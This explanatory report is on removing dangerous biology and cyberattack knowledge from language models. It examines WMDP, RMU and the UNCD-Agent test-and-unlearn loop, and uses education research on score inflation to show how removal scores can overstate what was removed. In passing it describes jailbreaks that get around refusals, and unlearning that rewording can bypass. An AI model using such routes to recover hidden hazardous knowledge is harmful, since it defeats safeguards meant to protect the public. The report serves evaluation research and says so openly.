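# When the Evaluator Also Writes the Training Data: Held-Out Checks on Removing Dangerous Knowledge from AI Models

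## What happens when one system tests a model and also writes its safety training?

Capability removal, which researchers usually call unlearning, means changing a trained AI model so that it loses a chosen body of knowledge or skill and keeps the rest. The models in this report are large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, and they pick up some things their developers don't want them to, such as how to make a virus spread more easily or how to break into a company's network.

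Developers have publicly worried about this for some time. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) collects three statements from that year. Google DeepMind wrote that revised versions of Gemini might, within months, reach the company's threshold for giving novices harmful help. Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI chose to treat its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. All three statements were precautionary, and none reported an attack.

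### Removing knowledge from a finished model

The usual safeguard is refusal training, in which a developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. Its weakness is that the knowledge stays in the model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) points out that attackers can get around refusals with specially built prompts, known as jailbreaks.

A developer can also filter the training data so that the model never learns the material. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), screening documents against a list of biology terms. In the milder version of the filter, a small classifier then rechecked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related text, more than ten times as many as safeguards added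 after training could withstand. So filtering works, at least at that size, but a developer has to do it before training, so it can't help with an existing model. Kale and Harris (2026) also note in *ConceptGuard* that hazardous material often arrives through web-scale data or other people's later training, where the developer has little control over the content. Filtering out a whole concept also removes its harmless uses. And O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt.

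Unlearning removes dangerous knowledge from a model that has already been trained. If it works, according to Li and colleagues, a jailbreak would no longer matter much, because an attacker who got past the model's refusals would find no dangerous knowledge to extract.

Researchers disagree about whether current unlearning methods erase knowledge as promised. Kale and Harris call unlearning "a candidate, not a settled solution", because some methods may only hide what they are supposed to erase. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), sorts methods by whether they aim to remove knowledge or only suppress its expression, and it counts training a model to answer "I don't know" as suppression. By that classification, unlearning and refusal training are less distinct than their names suggest. A later survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues,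 2026), sets a strict standard that an unlearned model must be equivalent to one retrained without the unwanted data, and it found no method that met this standard.

To unlearn something, a developer needs two collections of data. The forget set stands for what the model should lose, and the retain set for what it should keep. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), the method that Li and colleagues introduced, shows how the two work together. When the model processes text from the forget set, training pushes its activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, towards a fixed random direction, and later layers can then make little of them. When the model processes text from the retain set, training penalises any departure from the activations of the original model. The quantity that training minimises is a weighted sum,

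L = L_forget + α · L_retain,

where α sets how much keeping counts against losing. For biology, Li and colleagues built the forget set from research papers. Their retain set was ordinary Wikipedia text.

The words "stands for" matter in those definitions. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers use "unlearning" for two different goals. The first, which they call untraining, is to undo the effect of particular documents, for example when a person asks a company to delete their records. The ideal result is the model the company would have got by training again without those documents. Such a model may still know much of what they contain because it learned the same things elsewhere, just as a model trained without two particular circles can still recognise circles if the data includes plenty of others. Removing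 dangerous knowledge requires the second goal, a model that behaves as if it had never met *any* example of the thing, inside the forget set or outside it. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that in practice a developer may not be able to list every example, and that a partial list does not define exactly what the model ought to lose.

A forget set of this kind is therefore a sample, as are the tests that measure removal, and removal has to generalise beyond the forget set.

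### Measuring what is left

The standard test in this field is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Li and colleagues released in 2024. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, at a cost of over $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions cover precursors, neighbouring topics and components as a proxy for real weapons knowledge, because publishing that knowledge would defeat the purpose.

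Each question has four possible answers, and the scorer takes the letter from A to D that the model rates most probable. A model that guesses will get about 25% right. Removal aims to bring the score down to this chance level while leaving scores on other tests unchanged. With a small open model, Zephyr-7B, RMU cut the biology score from 63.7% to 31.2%, removing about 84% of the model's margin over chance. The cybersecurity score fell from 44.0% to 28.2%. The score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell by one point.

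O'Brien and colleagues found that 405 of the biology questions (31.81%) were answered correctly even when the question itself was withheld, presumably because the answer choices contain clues. A model with no relevant knowledge may therefore score somewhat above the 25% expected from guessing. A score far below 25% doesn't show that the knowledge was removed either, because the model has probably stopped giving sensible answers or learned to avoid the correct ones, and avoiding them requires some knowledge of which they are.

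Li and colleagues say that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into the long sequence of steps that a weapon requires. They also say that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use. Everything else depends on this second inference. It is reasonable enough for a model trained without regard to the test, but it needs more support once the test results begin to influence the training.

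### The test-and-unlearn loop

Steering of that sort is the whole idea of a test-and-unlearn loop. In outline it has four steps:

1. Test the model on questions sorted by topic, which gives a profile of what remains as well as an average.
2. Choose a target, usually a topic on which the model still scores well above chance.
3. Produce training data about that target. Another language model can write it.
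4. Retrain the model to unlearn the new data, and run the test again.

If something still stands out, the loop can repeat. In *Beyond Single-Value Metrics*, Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a working example, UNCD-Agent, to remove knowledge of cyberattacks.

Using one system for both jobs is appealing because its test results can show where more training data is needed. Suppose a test has ten topics with 100 questions each, and after a first round of unlearning the model scores 32% overall, which looks close to guessing. Nine topics at 27% and one at 77% would produce that average, and the model would then have kept nearly all of one subject. A developer who sees only the average may stop there, or may apply more unlearning to every topic and risk removing harmless knowledge. RMU, for example, removed a good deal of harmless introductory virology and computer security along with its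 targets. A developer who sees the score for each topic can put all the new data into the tenth and leave the other nine alone, along with any useful science close to them. Data from a language model also costs much less than expert labour, so the developer can repeat the cycle as often as they like.

Suppose the loop runs and the tenth topic drops from 77% to 30%. The overall score falls to 27.3%, and the developer reports success. The model may have lost its knowledge of the subject, or it may have lost only the ability to answer those 100 questions and others with the same wording and emphasis, while keeping most of the subject. The developer can't distinguish these outcomes with the test that guided the training, because it contains only the questions the training targeted.

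One way to find out is to ask the model 100 new, equally hard questions on the same topic. If it would have scored 77% on them before the retraining and scores 60% after it, the real fall is 17 points. The reported fall is 47 points, so the other 30 are score inflation.

The term "score inflation" comes from education. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) defines it as gains in scores larger than the improvement in pupils' mastery of the subject would warrant. It tends to appear where a school's reputation or funding depends on a test, and *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) lists it among the common unintended effects of such policies. Education researchers use three other terms that fit the loop rather well. The operational test is the one whose results carry consequences or, in a loop, steer the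 training. An audit test is a second test of the same subject, outside that pressure, which shows whether the gains carry over. The target of inference is the whole body of knowledge or skill that a score is meant to represent, such as all of tenth-grade mathematics or everything a model could contribute to a cyberattack.

An inflated school test score is too high. In capability removal, a lower score looks better, so an "inflated" score is one that has fallen further than the model's knowledge has.

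The two cases go wrong in different ways. A pupil who is tired or meets an unfamiliar style of question scores worse, which makes the school look worse. A model that garbles its answers or mishandles the format of a question also scores worse, but this makes the removal look better, so ordinary testing faults tend to count in the developer's favour. Scores also have a floor. Once a model is guessing on every question in a test, further unlearning cannot lower its expected score, and two models that both score 25% may retain very different amounts of what the test leaves out.

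### New questions, a new author, a new institution

The natural remedy is a separate check, but people who call for one may mean any of three things, each of which protects against a different problem.

The check may use new questions. A question is held-out here if it stays out of both the training data and every decision made during training. People forget the second condition. A developer who never trains on a test question but uses the results to pick the next target has still let the test shape the model. A loop's own test fails this condition at step two. Held-out questions can also be more or less new. Li and colleagues did not give RMU access to the WMDP questions, since they wanted a method that generalises from limited samples. But their biology forget set came from research papers that had also served as sources for the questions, so the training data covered some of the same subject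 matter.

The check may instead use a different author for the questions or a different model for grading. If a language model leaves part of a subject out of its test questions, it will probably leave it out of the training data it writes too, so that knowledge may remain in the tested model without the test detecting it. In UNCD-Agent, for instance, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote both the test questions and the additional training data. New questions from GPT-4o would quite possibly miss the same topics. Grading has a similar problem when a model has to judge free-text answers. Four-choice tests mostly avoid it because the chosen letter is either right or wrong.

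A different institution, with no stake in the result, may also run the check. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a version of the benchmark in a UK government code repository, lets anyone run the same 3,668 questions on a model of their choice after installing just two software packages. An outside body could then catch a developer who has misreported a score or published only the best of several runs. But it can't detect whether a model has been fitted to WMDP, because it uses the same questions.

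A loop can have any one of these safeguards without the others. A company might set aside 500 questions before training begins and use them only at the end, though its own staff wrote them with the same language model that wrote the training data. A government institute might rerun a public test that the developer has been using for months to guide its work. A developer might have a rival's model write the final test, then run the test itself and choose which results to publish. Each could truthfully describe its result as held-out or independently checked, and a reader who sees only that description cannot tell which weakness remains.

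Schools have used audit tests for decades, but the record for language models is much shorter. Comparing models to pupils is also only an analogy, since nobody pressures a model to pass, and unlearning, unlike an ordinary lesson, is meant to remove knowledge. The questions to answer are how much of the drop in a test-and-unlearn loop's own score reflects knowledge the model has really lost, and what kind of check from outside the loop, with which of these separations, would be enough to show it.

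## How does a test-and-unlearn loop work, and what did its first trial show?

UNCD-Agent, the loop that removes knowledge of cyberattacks, relies on a testing method called UNCD, short for "unlearning evaluation using cognitive diagnosis". Lang and colleagues released both in February 2025 and published a revised version that July. Nearly all of their experiments concern the testing method. They tried the loop on seven models and describe only one round on each.

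### Models as students

Cognitive diagnosis is a family of statistical methods from education research for working out, from a pupil's right and wrong answers, which parts of a subject the pupil has mastered. A teacher can't tell from a mark of 60% in mathematics whether to go back over fractions or geometry. To find out, the teacher needs a record of which questions involved which topics. This record is the Q-matrix, a table with a row for every question and a column for every concept, with a 1 where the question requires the concept and a 0 where it doesn't. A question about sharing three pizzas among four people might have a 1 under fractions and division and a 0 under geometry.

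Lang and colleagues treated each copy of a language model as a student. They applied eight unlearning methods to each of two open models, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, and saved a copy at four points during each run. Counting the original, that gave 33 students per model, which is very few for this kind of statistics. To get more, they drew random samples from each copy's answers and treated every sample as another student. Resampling makes the statistics easier to fit but adds no new evidence about what a model knows.

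For student *i* and question *j*, the predicted probability of a right answer is

ŷ_ij = σ( f( (θ_i − β_j) ⊙ Q_j ) ).

θ_i lists the student's mastery of each concept, and β_j lists the question's difficulty on each concept. Subtracting β_j from θ_i gives the student's margin on each concept. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each margin by the matching entry in the question's row of the Q-matrix, which sets the margin to zero for every concept the question doesn't involve. The function f combines the remaining margins and can only rise as mastery rises. σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

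Suppose a question about privilege escalation, which means gaining administrator rights on a machine one has already broken into, has a difficulty of 0.5. A model with a mastery of 0.8 on that concept has a margin of +0.3 and will probably answer correctly, while a model with a mastery of 0.2 has a margin of −0.3 and probably won't. Neither model's knowledge of phishing matters, because the Q-matrix has a 0 for phishing on this question.

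Nobody can observe θ or β directly. The software starts with guesses and adjusts them until the predicted answers match the recorded ones as closely as possible. The fitted θ then serves as the model's knowledge state F_s, with one value for each of the K attack concepts, and the average of those values is the mastery score:

M_s = (F_s1 + F_s2 + … + F_sK) / K.

M_s counts every concept equally. Plain accuracy gives more weight to concepts with more questions.

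Lang and colleagues computed M_s in three ways. NCDM, a neural network, used answers to 5,000 questions. ICDM, which also links each student to its neighbours in a graph, needed about 2,500. In the few-shot method, which requires no fitting, OpenAI's GPT-4o uses a model's answers to 100 questions to label its grasp of each concept "good", "fair" or "bad", and these labels are then converted to numbers.

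### The questions and the forget set

The concepts come from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. It groups techniques (how an attacker does something) under tactics (what the attacker wants to achieve) and also describes real attack software. Lang and colleagues used the tactics as their domains. Their main table has 13 of them and their appendix has 14, and they don't explain the difference.

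GPT-4o wrote the four-choice questions in the collection, which is called UNCD-Cyber. For about 26,000 easy questions, the prompt gave the name and description of a single technique. For about 8,000 hard ones, GPT-4o had to invent a scenario around a named piece of attack software, and these involve an average of 2.1 techniques each. Another 2,000 questions cover ordinary computer science, knowledge the models should keep. Seven doctoral students in computer science reviewed the questions for accuracy, relevance and quality. If they divided the work evenly, each read more than 5,000 questions.

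The forget set came from a different source, threat intelligence reports in which security researchers describe attacks. Lang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to score each report from 0 to 5 for how much usable attack detail it contained. Text that scored 5 went into the forget set (about 4,900 samples), and text that scored below 2 went into the retain set (about 8,300). They discarded everything in between to keep the two sets clearly apart.

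The eight unlearning methods are variations on four ideas. Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse, so each step makes the forget text less probable. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also lowers that probability but discourages the model from drifting too far from the original. RMU disrupts the model's activations on forget text. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to be *better* at the forget text, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original. The other four methods protect the retain set by combining gradient ascent or NPO with either ordinary training on retain text or a penalty for responding to that text differently from the original model.

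### What the diagnosis found

Here are some of the results. All are percentages except fluency, which a separate benchmark scores from 1 to 10.

| Model and method | Attack questions | M_s (NCDM) | Harmless computer science | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 62.0 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 5.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 13.9 | 7.8 | 16.0 | 28.6 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 16.8 | 21.1 | 30.2 | 59.8 | 3.97 |
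| NPO + retain training | 50.1 | 48.0 | 55.3 | 60.0 | 5.18 |
| RMU | 58.7 | 55.4 | 56.6 | 61.1 | 5.39 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 58.9 | 59.4 | 54.2 | 59.1 | 1.71 |
| Gradient ascent | 12.3 | 16.3 | 15.8 | 24.7 | 1.00 |
| RMU | 48.9 | 49.2 | 49.6 | 49.9 | 1.58 |

None of these methods removed the dangerous knowledge while leaving the models otherwise intact. Gradient ascent alone made their output incoherent, as the fluency score of 1.00 indicates. Adding retain training kept Llama's general knowledge nearly intact, but its score on harmless computer science still fell by almost half. RMU removed very little from Llama, which is surprising given how well it did on WMDP with Zephyr-7B. However, the questions and the forget set were different here, and Lang and colleagues reused the settings chosen for Zephyr, so the weak result may be due more to the settings than to the method.

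After gradient ascent, Llama got 13.9% of the attack questions right, far below the 25% expected from guessing. It got 16.0% on the harmless computer science questions, which GPT-4o also wrote, but 28.6% on MMLU, which people compiled. Mistral shows the same pattern. One possible explanation is that the broken models choose the same letter nearly every time and that GPT-4o rarely made that letter the right answer, even though its instructions asked for a random spread. This is only a guess, because Lang and colleagues don't report how often each letter was correct. If it is right, part of the biggest drops comes from how GPT-4o distributed the correct letters, and the lowest score to expect on this test is below 25%.

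The diagnosis adds detail that a single score can't provide. Llama after gradient ascent with retain training looks thoroughly unlearned at 16.8% accuracy, yet its profile still shows some proficiency in "collection", the gathering of data from a compromised network. NPO with retain training reduced proficiency fairly evenly across all the domains, although "reconnaissance" fell less than most. Two other versions of Llama had nearly the same accuracy, 56.3% and 57.4%, but very different profiles. One had lost a little in several domains, and the other had lost mainly "resource development".

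It is harder to say whether the profile is accurate. Across the models, the correlation between M_s and plain accuracy was 0.93 for NCDM, 0.96 for ICDM and 0.66 for the few-shot method, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Lang and colleagues take the 0.93 as validation of M_s. But accuracy is not an independent check, because both measures come from the same answers. Accuracy counts the right ones, and M_s is an estimate from the pattern of right and wrong ones. Anything that makes a model answer badly will therefore lower both, whether the model has lost knowledge or merely stopped working.

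Accuracy on the attack questions correlates even more strongly, at 0.97, with accuracy on the *harmless* computer science questions. A high correlation among these models may therefore show little more than that some still function and others don't. The published margins of error don't settle the matter either, because some contain obvious mistakes. For Mistral after gradient ascent, the average ICDM mastery is 3.67, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 33.94 to 39.54.

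### One round of the loop

UNCD-Agent starts once an ordinary round of unlearning has stopped making progress. It flags any model whose accuracy on the attack questions is still well above 25%. In the trial, Lang and colleagues continued with Llama after four of the methods, where it scored 56% to 59%, and with Mistral after three, where it scored 49% to 52%. They left out Llama after NPO with retain training, which scored 50.1%, without giving a reason.

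The next step is to choose a concept from the mastery profile. Lang and colleagues say this can be done by hand or with a statistical threshold, but they don't say which method they used. They chose privilege escalation for all four versions of Llama and "initial access", the ways an attacker first gets into a network, for the three versions of Mistral.

Lang and colleagues then had GPT-4o go through the threat reports again and copy out any content about the chosen concept, without comment, or return nothing if a text had none. They trained the models to unlearn these extracts, then diagnosed the models again.

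Proficiency on the chosen concept fell, which Lang and colleagues show in a chart but give no figures for in the text. In February they added that the agent "still suffers from a slight utility degradation", meaning the models also lost some useful ability. The July version omits that remark and calls the agent "a promising test-and-unlearn baseline".

This is a weaker trial of the loop than it may seem, because the case for a loop rests on a model that has forgotten nearly everything except one stubborn topic, and none of the seven models had. All of them still answered about half of the attack questions or more, and their scores were within about ten points of the originals. The experiment therefore shows, unsurprisingly, that when a model still knows most of a subject, further unlearning on one topic lowers its score on that topic. Lang and colleagues describe no comparison in which a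 model received the same amount of extra unlearning on a different topic, so the effect of choosing the right target remains unknown.

The overall score couldn't have shown much about whether the round worked. UNCD-Cyber has 1,338 questions on privilege escalation and 1,375 on initial access, each about 4% of the total. If a model fell from 57% to pure guessing on one of these domains, its overall accuracy would drop by little more than a point. Only the chosen domain's score could show that the round had worked, and the domain was chosen because of that same score. Some of the fall might be due to chance, since a domain picked for its high score will tend to score a little lower on a retest.

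### GPT-4o's four jobs

GPT-4o was involved in almost every stage. It wrote the test questions, scored the reports to determine what counted as dangerous or safe, and selected the extra training data for the loop. In the few-shot method, it also made the diagnosis. Lang and colleagues say they used it to "process or generate" data, but for the extra data in this trial they prompted it only to extract text. The wording therefore came from the reports, but GPT-4o chose what was relevant, so the data may still have the same gaps as its test questions.

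This design has a reasonable defence. The test questions came from ATT&CK's descriptions and the training text came from threat reports, so the models did not simply unlearn reworded test questions. The doctoral students would have caught many faulty questions, though such a review can easily miss topics that no question covers. A program, not GPT-4o, graded the answers for NCDM and ICDM by checking whether the letter to which the tested model gave the highest probability, out of four, matched the key.

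The best point in the loop's favour is that little information passed from the test to the training. When GPT-4o collected the extra data, its prompt contained a concept's name, a definition and some examples of related content, but no test questions and no record of which ones the model had got right. In effect, the test supplied one choice out of 14, which leaves little room for fitting a model to particular questions. There would be much more room if the loop ran for 50 rounds, or if it sent the data writer the questions the model still got right.

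Score inflation is possible here, but nobody has measured it, and the trial is not evidence that it occurred. Measuring it would require questions that weren't used to choose the target, and Lang and colleagues don't report any. They acknowledge part of the problem in the July version, where they list the use of a single AI model to generate the evaluation data as a limitation and recommend using several.

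*Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test, though in a different setting. The team searched the activations of unlearned models for traces of facts about invented authors, then trained models to lower the score on that audit. The score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of forgotten facts that came back after brief retraining rose from 28% to 39%. These numbers can't be applied to UNCD-Agent, because the audit examines activations instead of answers and the method has no step that picks topics or writes data. They do show that a removal score can improve while the removed knowledge becomes easier to recover.

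### Letting the model write its own forget set

Later work has mostly changed who writes the data. In *Reveal and Release*, Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) had the model due to undergo unlearning write it. They reasoned that outside data misses some of the model's knowledge and includes other knowledge that the model should keep.

The "reveal" stage searches for instructions that make the model produce useful forget data. It scores each candidate instruction on how relevant the resulting text is to the target and how varied it is, and combines the two scores so that a poor result on either drags the total down. A small neural network learns which instructions tend to score well and suggests what to try next. When the target was toxic language, the search ended up with three nearly identical instructions, all asking for a response that was "toxic and insulting". For coding ability, the model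 wrote 1,009 programs, compared with the 374 reference solutions in the original dataset.

The "release" stage works by addition and subtraction. Xie and colleagues train a small set of add-on weights on the forget data, which captures the unwanted ability, and subtract it from the model. This does some damage, so they train a second set on retain data and add it, then train a new forget set and subtract again. After the initial subtraction, each round changes the model's weights Φ to

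Φ + λ · Δ_retain − μ · Δ_forget,

where the two Δ terms are the add-on weights. They choose λ so that the model recovers at least 95% of the usefulness it had at the start of the round. They choose μ so that the forget score falls by at least 90% within the round, or at least falls further than usefulness does.

With a version of Llama-3-8B, the success rate on a set of programming problems dropped from 69.3% to 0.3%. On a stricter version of the set with 35 times as many test cases, it dropped from 56.6% to zero. Accuracy on school mathematics, an ability the model was supposed to keep, fell from 74.4% to 65.1%. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues made the model worse at recognising people's names in text. They compared self-written data with outside data at the same level of forgetting. The average score on the kinds of name the model should still recognise, such as places and organisations,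 was 0.280 with self-written data and 0.228 with outside data. On this evidence, using a model's own text does less harm to its other abilities, although none of these tasks involved dangerous knowledge.

For the coding task, the problems came from existing datasets, so the model that wrote the forget data didn't also write the test. But the loop and the evaluation both used the programs' success rate, the loop to help decide which self-written data was relevant and the evaluation to measure how much ability remained. Xie and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, arguing that any evaluation needs such a metric anyway. That is true, but a developer need not use the same metric for both purposes.

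Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, applied the same approach to WMDP and other benchmarks. They added jailbreak prompts to draw out material that ordinary requests miss. This addresses a weakness of self-written data. Knowledge that no prompt brings out will be missing from the forget set, and a test that also relies on prompts may well miss it too.

A loop can also use a language model to write the training data but take its test from someone else. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to write biosecurity textbook chapters for four levels of reader, from primary school to PhD. They used the 20,000 longest sentences as a forget set and measured the results on WMDP's questions, which experts wrote without GPT-4o-mini. With RMU on a Mistral model, the biology score fell from 67.5% to 30.9%, the same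 as with the experts' forget set. On a Llama model, the experts' data lowered the score from 71.0% to 27.8%, but the synthetic textbooks lowered it only to 49.2%. The test was not fully held-out, because Zhu and colleagues used WMDP scores, along with scores for general ability, to choose the best training settings for each method.

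## Why can a removal score improve more than the removal itself?

More than twenty years before UNCD-Agent was built, education researchers explained how a score can improve more than what it measures. In *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) wanted a way to tell real gains from inflated ones, because they thought the traditional checks on a test were inadequate once people were under pressure to raise scores. Koretz and Béguin later restated the account in compact mathematical form. Very little of it is specific to children, so it can also describe a model's removal score, though only by analogy.

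### Test weights and inference weights

The account treats a test as a collection of performance elements. The term is deliberately vague and covers anything that affects either the score or the conclusions people draw from it. Knowing how to add fractions is a performance element, and so is being at ease with multiple-choice questions. If π₁ to πₙ measure how well someone performs on each of n elements, the score ζ is some function of them:

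ζ = f(π₁, π₂, …, πₙ).

An element's test weight is the partial derivative of the score with respect to that element,

λᵢ = ∂ζ / ∂πᵢ,

which is how fast the score changes when performance on element *i* changes and everything else stays the same. If getting 10 points better at fractions raises a pupil's total by 2 points, fractions have a test weight of 0.2.

Each element also has an inference weight, which is its importance to the target of inference. No formula gives this weight, and Koretz and Béguin say that people usually specify it vaguely and incompletely. The two kinds of weight can differ greatly. *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) gives an example from New York's eighth-grade algebra standards. One standard, on the angles that a line makes when it crosses parallel lines, came up six times in the first four years of the state's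 tests. Another, on understanding that numerical information can take arithmetic, algebraic or graphical form, never came up, although nothing in the curriculum indicated that the angles mattered more.

The weights sort the elements into three groups. The last column is the analogy with removal.

| Elements | Test weight | Inference weight | In school | In capability removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
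| Tested | Above zero | Above zero | The angles standard | An attack technique that the test asks about |
| Omitted | Zero | Above zero | The standard that never came up | A dangerous technique that no question covers |
| Irrelevant | Above zero | Zero | Ease with multiple-choice questions | Clues in the answer choices |

A test of a broad subject always leaves out a large part of it. According to Koretz and Béguin, even a test with a question on every standard omits most of the subject, because an examiner could test each standard in many different ways. The same must be true of UNCD's mastery score, even though it counts every attack concept equally, because each concept contains far more than its questions can cover.

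A test that covers only part of a subject can still give an accurate score, because pupils who do well on one part of mathematics, for example, tend to do well on the rest. In an interview with Education Week (2008), Koretz compares a test to a political poll, which uses a small sample to describe millions of voters. Scores become inflated when people focus on the sample itself. A campaign that learned which thousand voters the pollster would call, and visited only them, would soon have a large lead in the poll without improving its position in the election. Koretz adds that a test perfectly aligned with the curriculum is just as vulnerable to this inflation.

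Ho and Polikoff conclude that evidence of a test's validity gathered when little depended on it can't justify using the test for accountability. Likewise, the expert checks on WMDP's questions can't justify using WMDP to judge a model whose training was guided by it.

### Reallocation

Teachers can respond to a test by spending more time teaching, working harder or finding better methods, all of which should produce real learning. They can also cheat. Koretz and colleagues were most interested in two responses between these extremes, which they called reallocation and coaching.

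Reallocation within a subject means moving teaching time from content with a low test weight to content with a high one. This can be a good idea if a teacher has been neglecting something important, but it inflates the score when the content that loses time has a substantial inference weight. The result on each tested element can still be accurate. A class that spends an extra month on parallel lines does know more about parallel lines, and the error arises only when somebody reads the total score as a measure of how much algebra the class knows.

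In removal, reallocation means aiming the forget data at the concepts in the test. A test-and-unlearn loop does this by design, and it can never target a concept missing from the test's list. Koretz points out that a predictable test inflates scores only if teachers notice what is predictable and can exploit it. A loop meets both conditions because its diagnosis shows which tested concepts remain in the model and its new training data targets them.

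Suppose, as an invented example, that a dangerous capability consists of ten equally important sub-skills. A model scores 60% on four-choice questions about each sub-skill, but the developer's test covers only four of them. After a few rounds of the loop, the model's score on the four tested sub-skills falls to 27%. Its score on the other six falls to 48%, because removing some knowledge tends to damage related knowledge.

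Guessing gives 25%, so the model started 35 points above chance. On the developer's test, the share of that margin removed is

(60 − 27) / (60 − 25) = 33 / 35 ≈ 94%.

The average over all ten skills is now (4 × 27 + 6 × 48) / 10 = 39.6%, and the share really removed is

(60 − 39.6) / (60 − 25) = 20.4 / 35 ≈ 58%.

The test suggests that this developer has nearly finished the removal. The loop's results also suggest this, since none of its four concepts stands out any more, but the loop cannot find the six skills on which the model still scores well above chance.

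The weights show where the gap comes from. If the score is a weighted average, and wᵢ is the inference weight of skill *i* and dᵢ the number of points by which it fell, then

inflation = Σ (λᵢ − wᵢ) · dᵢ.

Each tested skill has a test weight of 0.25 and an inference weight of 0.10. Each omitted skill has a test weight of zero and the same inference weight of 0.10. The sum is 4 × 0.15 × 33 − 6 × 0.10 × 12 = 12.6 points, which is the difference between the 33-point fall on the test and the 20.4-point fall in the capability. (Treating inference weights as exact numbers is a simplification. Koretz and Béguin doubt that anyone can readily formalise them.)

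If all ten skills had fallen by the same amount, the formula would give zero, whatever the weights. A narrow test therefore doesn't inflate the score as long as training affects tested and omitted skills equally. The inflation grows as training concentrates on the tested skills. New questions about the same four skills would not reveal the problem, because the model would score 27% on those too.

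### Coaching

Coaching means preparing pupils for narrow, often incidental details of a test. The best-known example involves Pythagoras's theorem, which says that the squares of the two short sides of a right-angled triangle add up to the square of the longest side. Examiners like whole-number answers, which only certain triangles give, so one preparation book for the Massachusetts tenth-grade test advised pupils to memorize the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 and their multiples. A pupil who has learned only these ratios can find the longest side when the short sides are 6 and 8 (it is 10), but not when they are 4 and 5 (it is about 6.4).

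Reallocation would distort only the total score, whereas coaching distorts the score for this topic, because the pupil appears to know the theorem but doesn't. A teacher who checked the scores topic by topic would therefore miss the coaching.

Tests make this easier by reusing the same kinds of question. Koretz looked at a New York standard on applying percentages to things such as tax, interest and sale prices. Of the 12 questions on it over five years, 11 gave a starting amount and a percentage and asked either for the product or for the new total. Reusing old questions as templates is cheap, and similar questions also make scores easier to compare from year to year. But Koretz thinks the resulting estimate of achievement, though more precise, is often badly misleading. A language model that writes thousands of questions from one prompt presumably falls into patterns too, and a test made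 that way may be at least as repetitive.

Training meant to remove a capability could make a model answer incorrectly even though it still has the knowledge, the reverse of coaching a pupil to answer correctly without it. Suppose a model now fails every question about a 3:4:5 triangle but still finds the long side of a right triangle whose short sides are 4 and 5. Its score has fallen even though it can still apply the Pythagorean theorem. Training could similarly make a model fail when it has to choose a letter from A to D, or when a question names the dangerous thing directly.

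Researchers have found this kind of behaviour in unlearned models. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) reports that developers often train an unlearning method on only one format, and that current methods often act on particular words and sequences instead of the concept, so replacing some of the words can bypass the unlearning. The problem is particularly severe for methods that teach the model to refuse, because the refusal becomes tied to cues in the format.

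*ShadowBench* (2026) compares questions that name an entity the model should have forgotten with questions that approach it indirectly. The clearest case is the open model Qwen3-8B after a version of NPO, one of three methods that Lang and colleagues tried. On direct questions, the overlap between its answers and the reference answers fell from 0.311 to 0.112. On indirect questions, its accuracy fell from 100% to 64.9%. The measures differ, so the two falls aren't strictly comparable. Accuracy on a control that should have stayed at 100% also fell, to 75.8%, which suggests that some of the loss on indirect questions was general damage. The two other methods barely lowered the overlap on direct questions. With Llama-3-8B, all three methods cut accuracy on indirect questions to 40% or less, but they also severely damaged the model, cutting accuracy on the control to about half or below.

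These experiments show that removal can depend on wording, but not that a loop causes this dependence, since nobody used repeated test results to steer the training. More likely, the model learned to respond to the particular form of the forget data. A loop could strengthen the dependence if its test and its data were phrased in similar ways.

Coaching and reallocation can also occur together. Suppose the model in the earlier example scores 27% on the four tested skills when questions are in the test's style, but 40% when they are asked in other ways. Its average over all ten skills is then 44.8%, and the share actually removed is 43%, while the developer's test still shows 94%.

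Koretz and Béguin argue that a test-score gain that depends on the test's format is a reason for doubt, because format is usually irrelevant to what a score is supposed to mean. They were responding to advice from an official panel in the United States. After Congress made test-based accountability in education national policy, the panel considered how to use a separate national test to check the states' own tests. It advised treating any growth on the national test as confirmation of growth on a state's test, partly because the two differed in format. A developer might similarly argue that some disagreement between tests of removal is to be expected when their formats differ. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) raises the same concern as Koretz and Béguin, about unlearning methods that look successful only under narrow test conditions.

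### Where the comparison with schools fails

A school has a fixed number of hours, so more time on one topic means less on another. Unlearning has no such limit, and training a model to lose one skill can also damage related skills. In the ten-skill example, the six untested skills fell by 12 points even though the training didn't target them. This spillover reduces inflation, and enough of it might remove an untested dangerous skill along with the tested ones.

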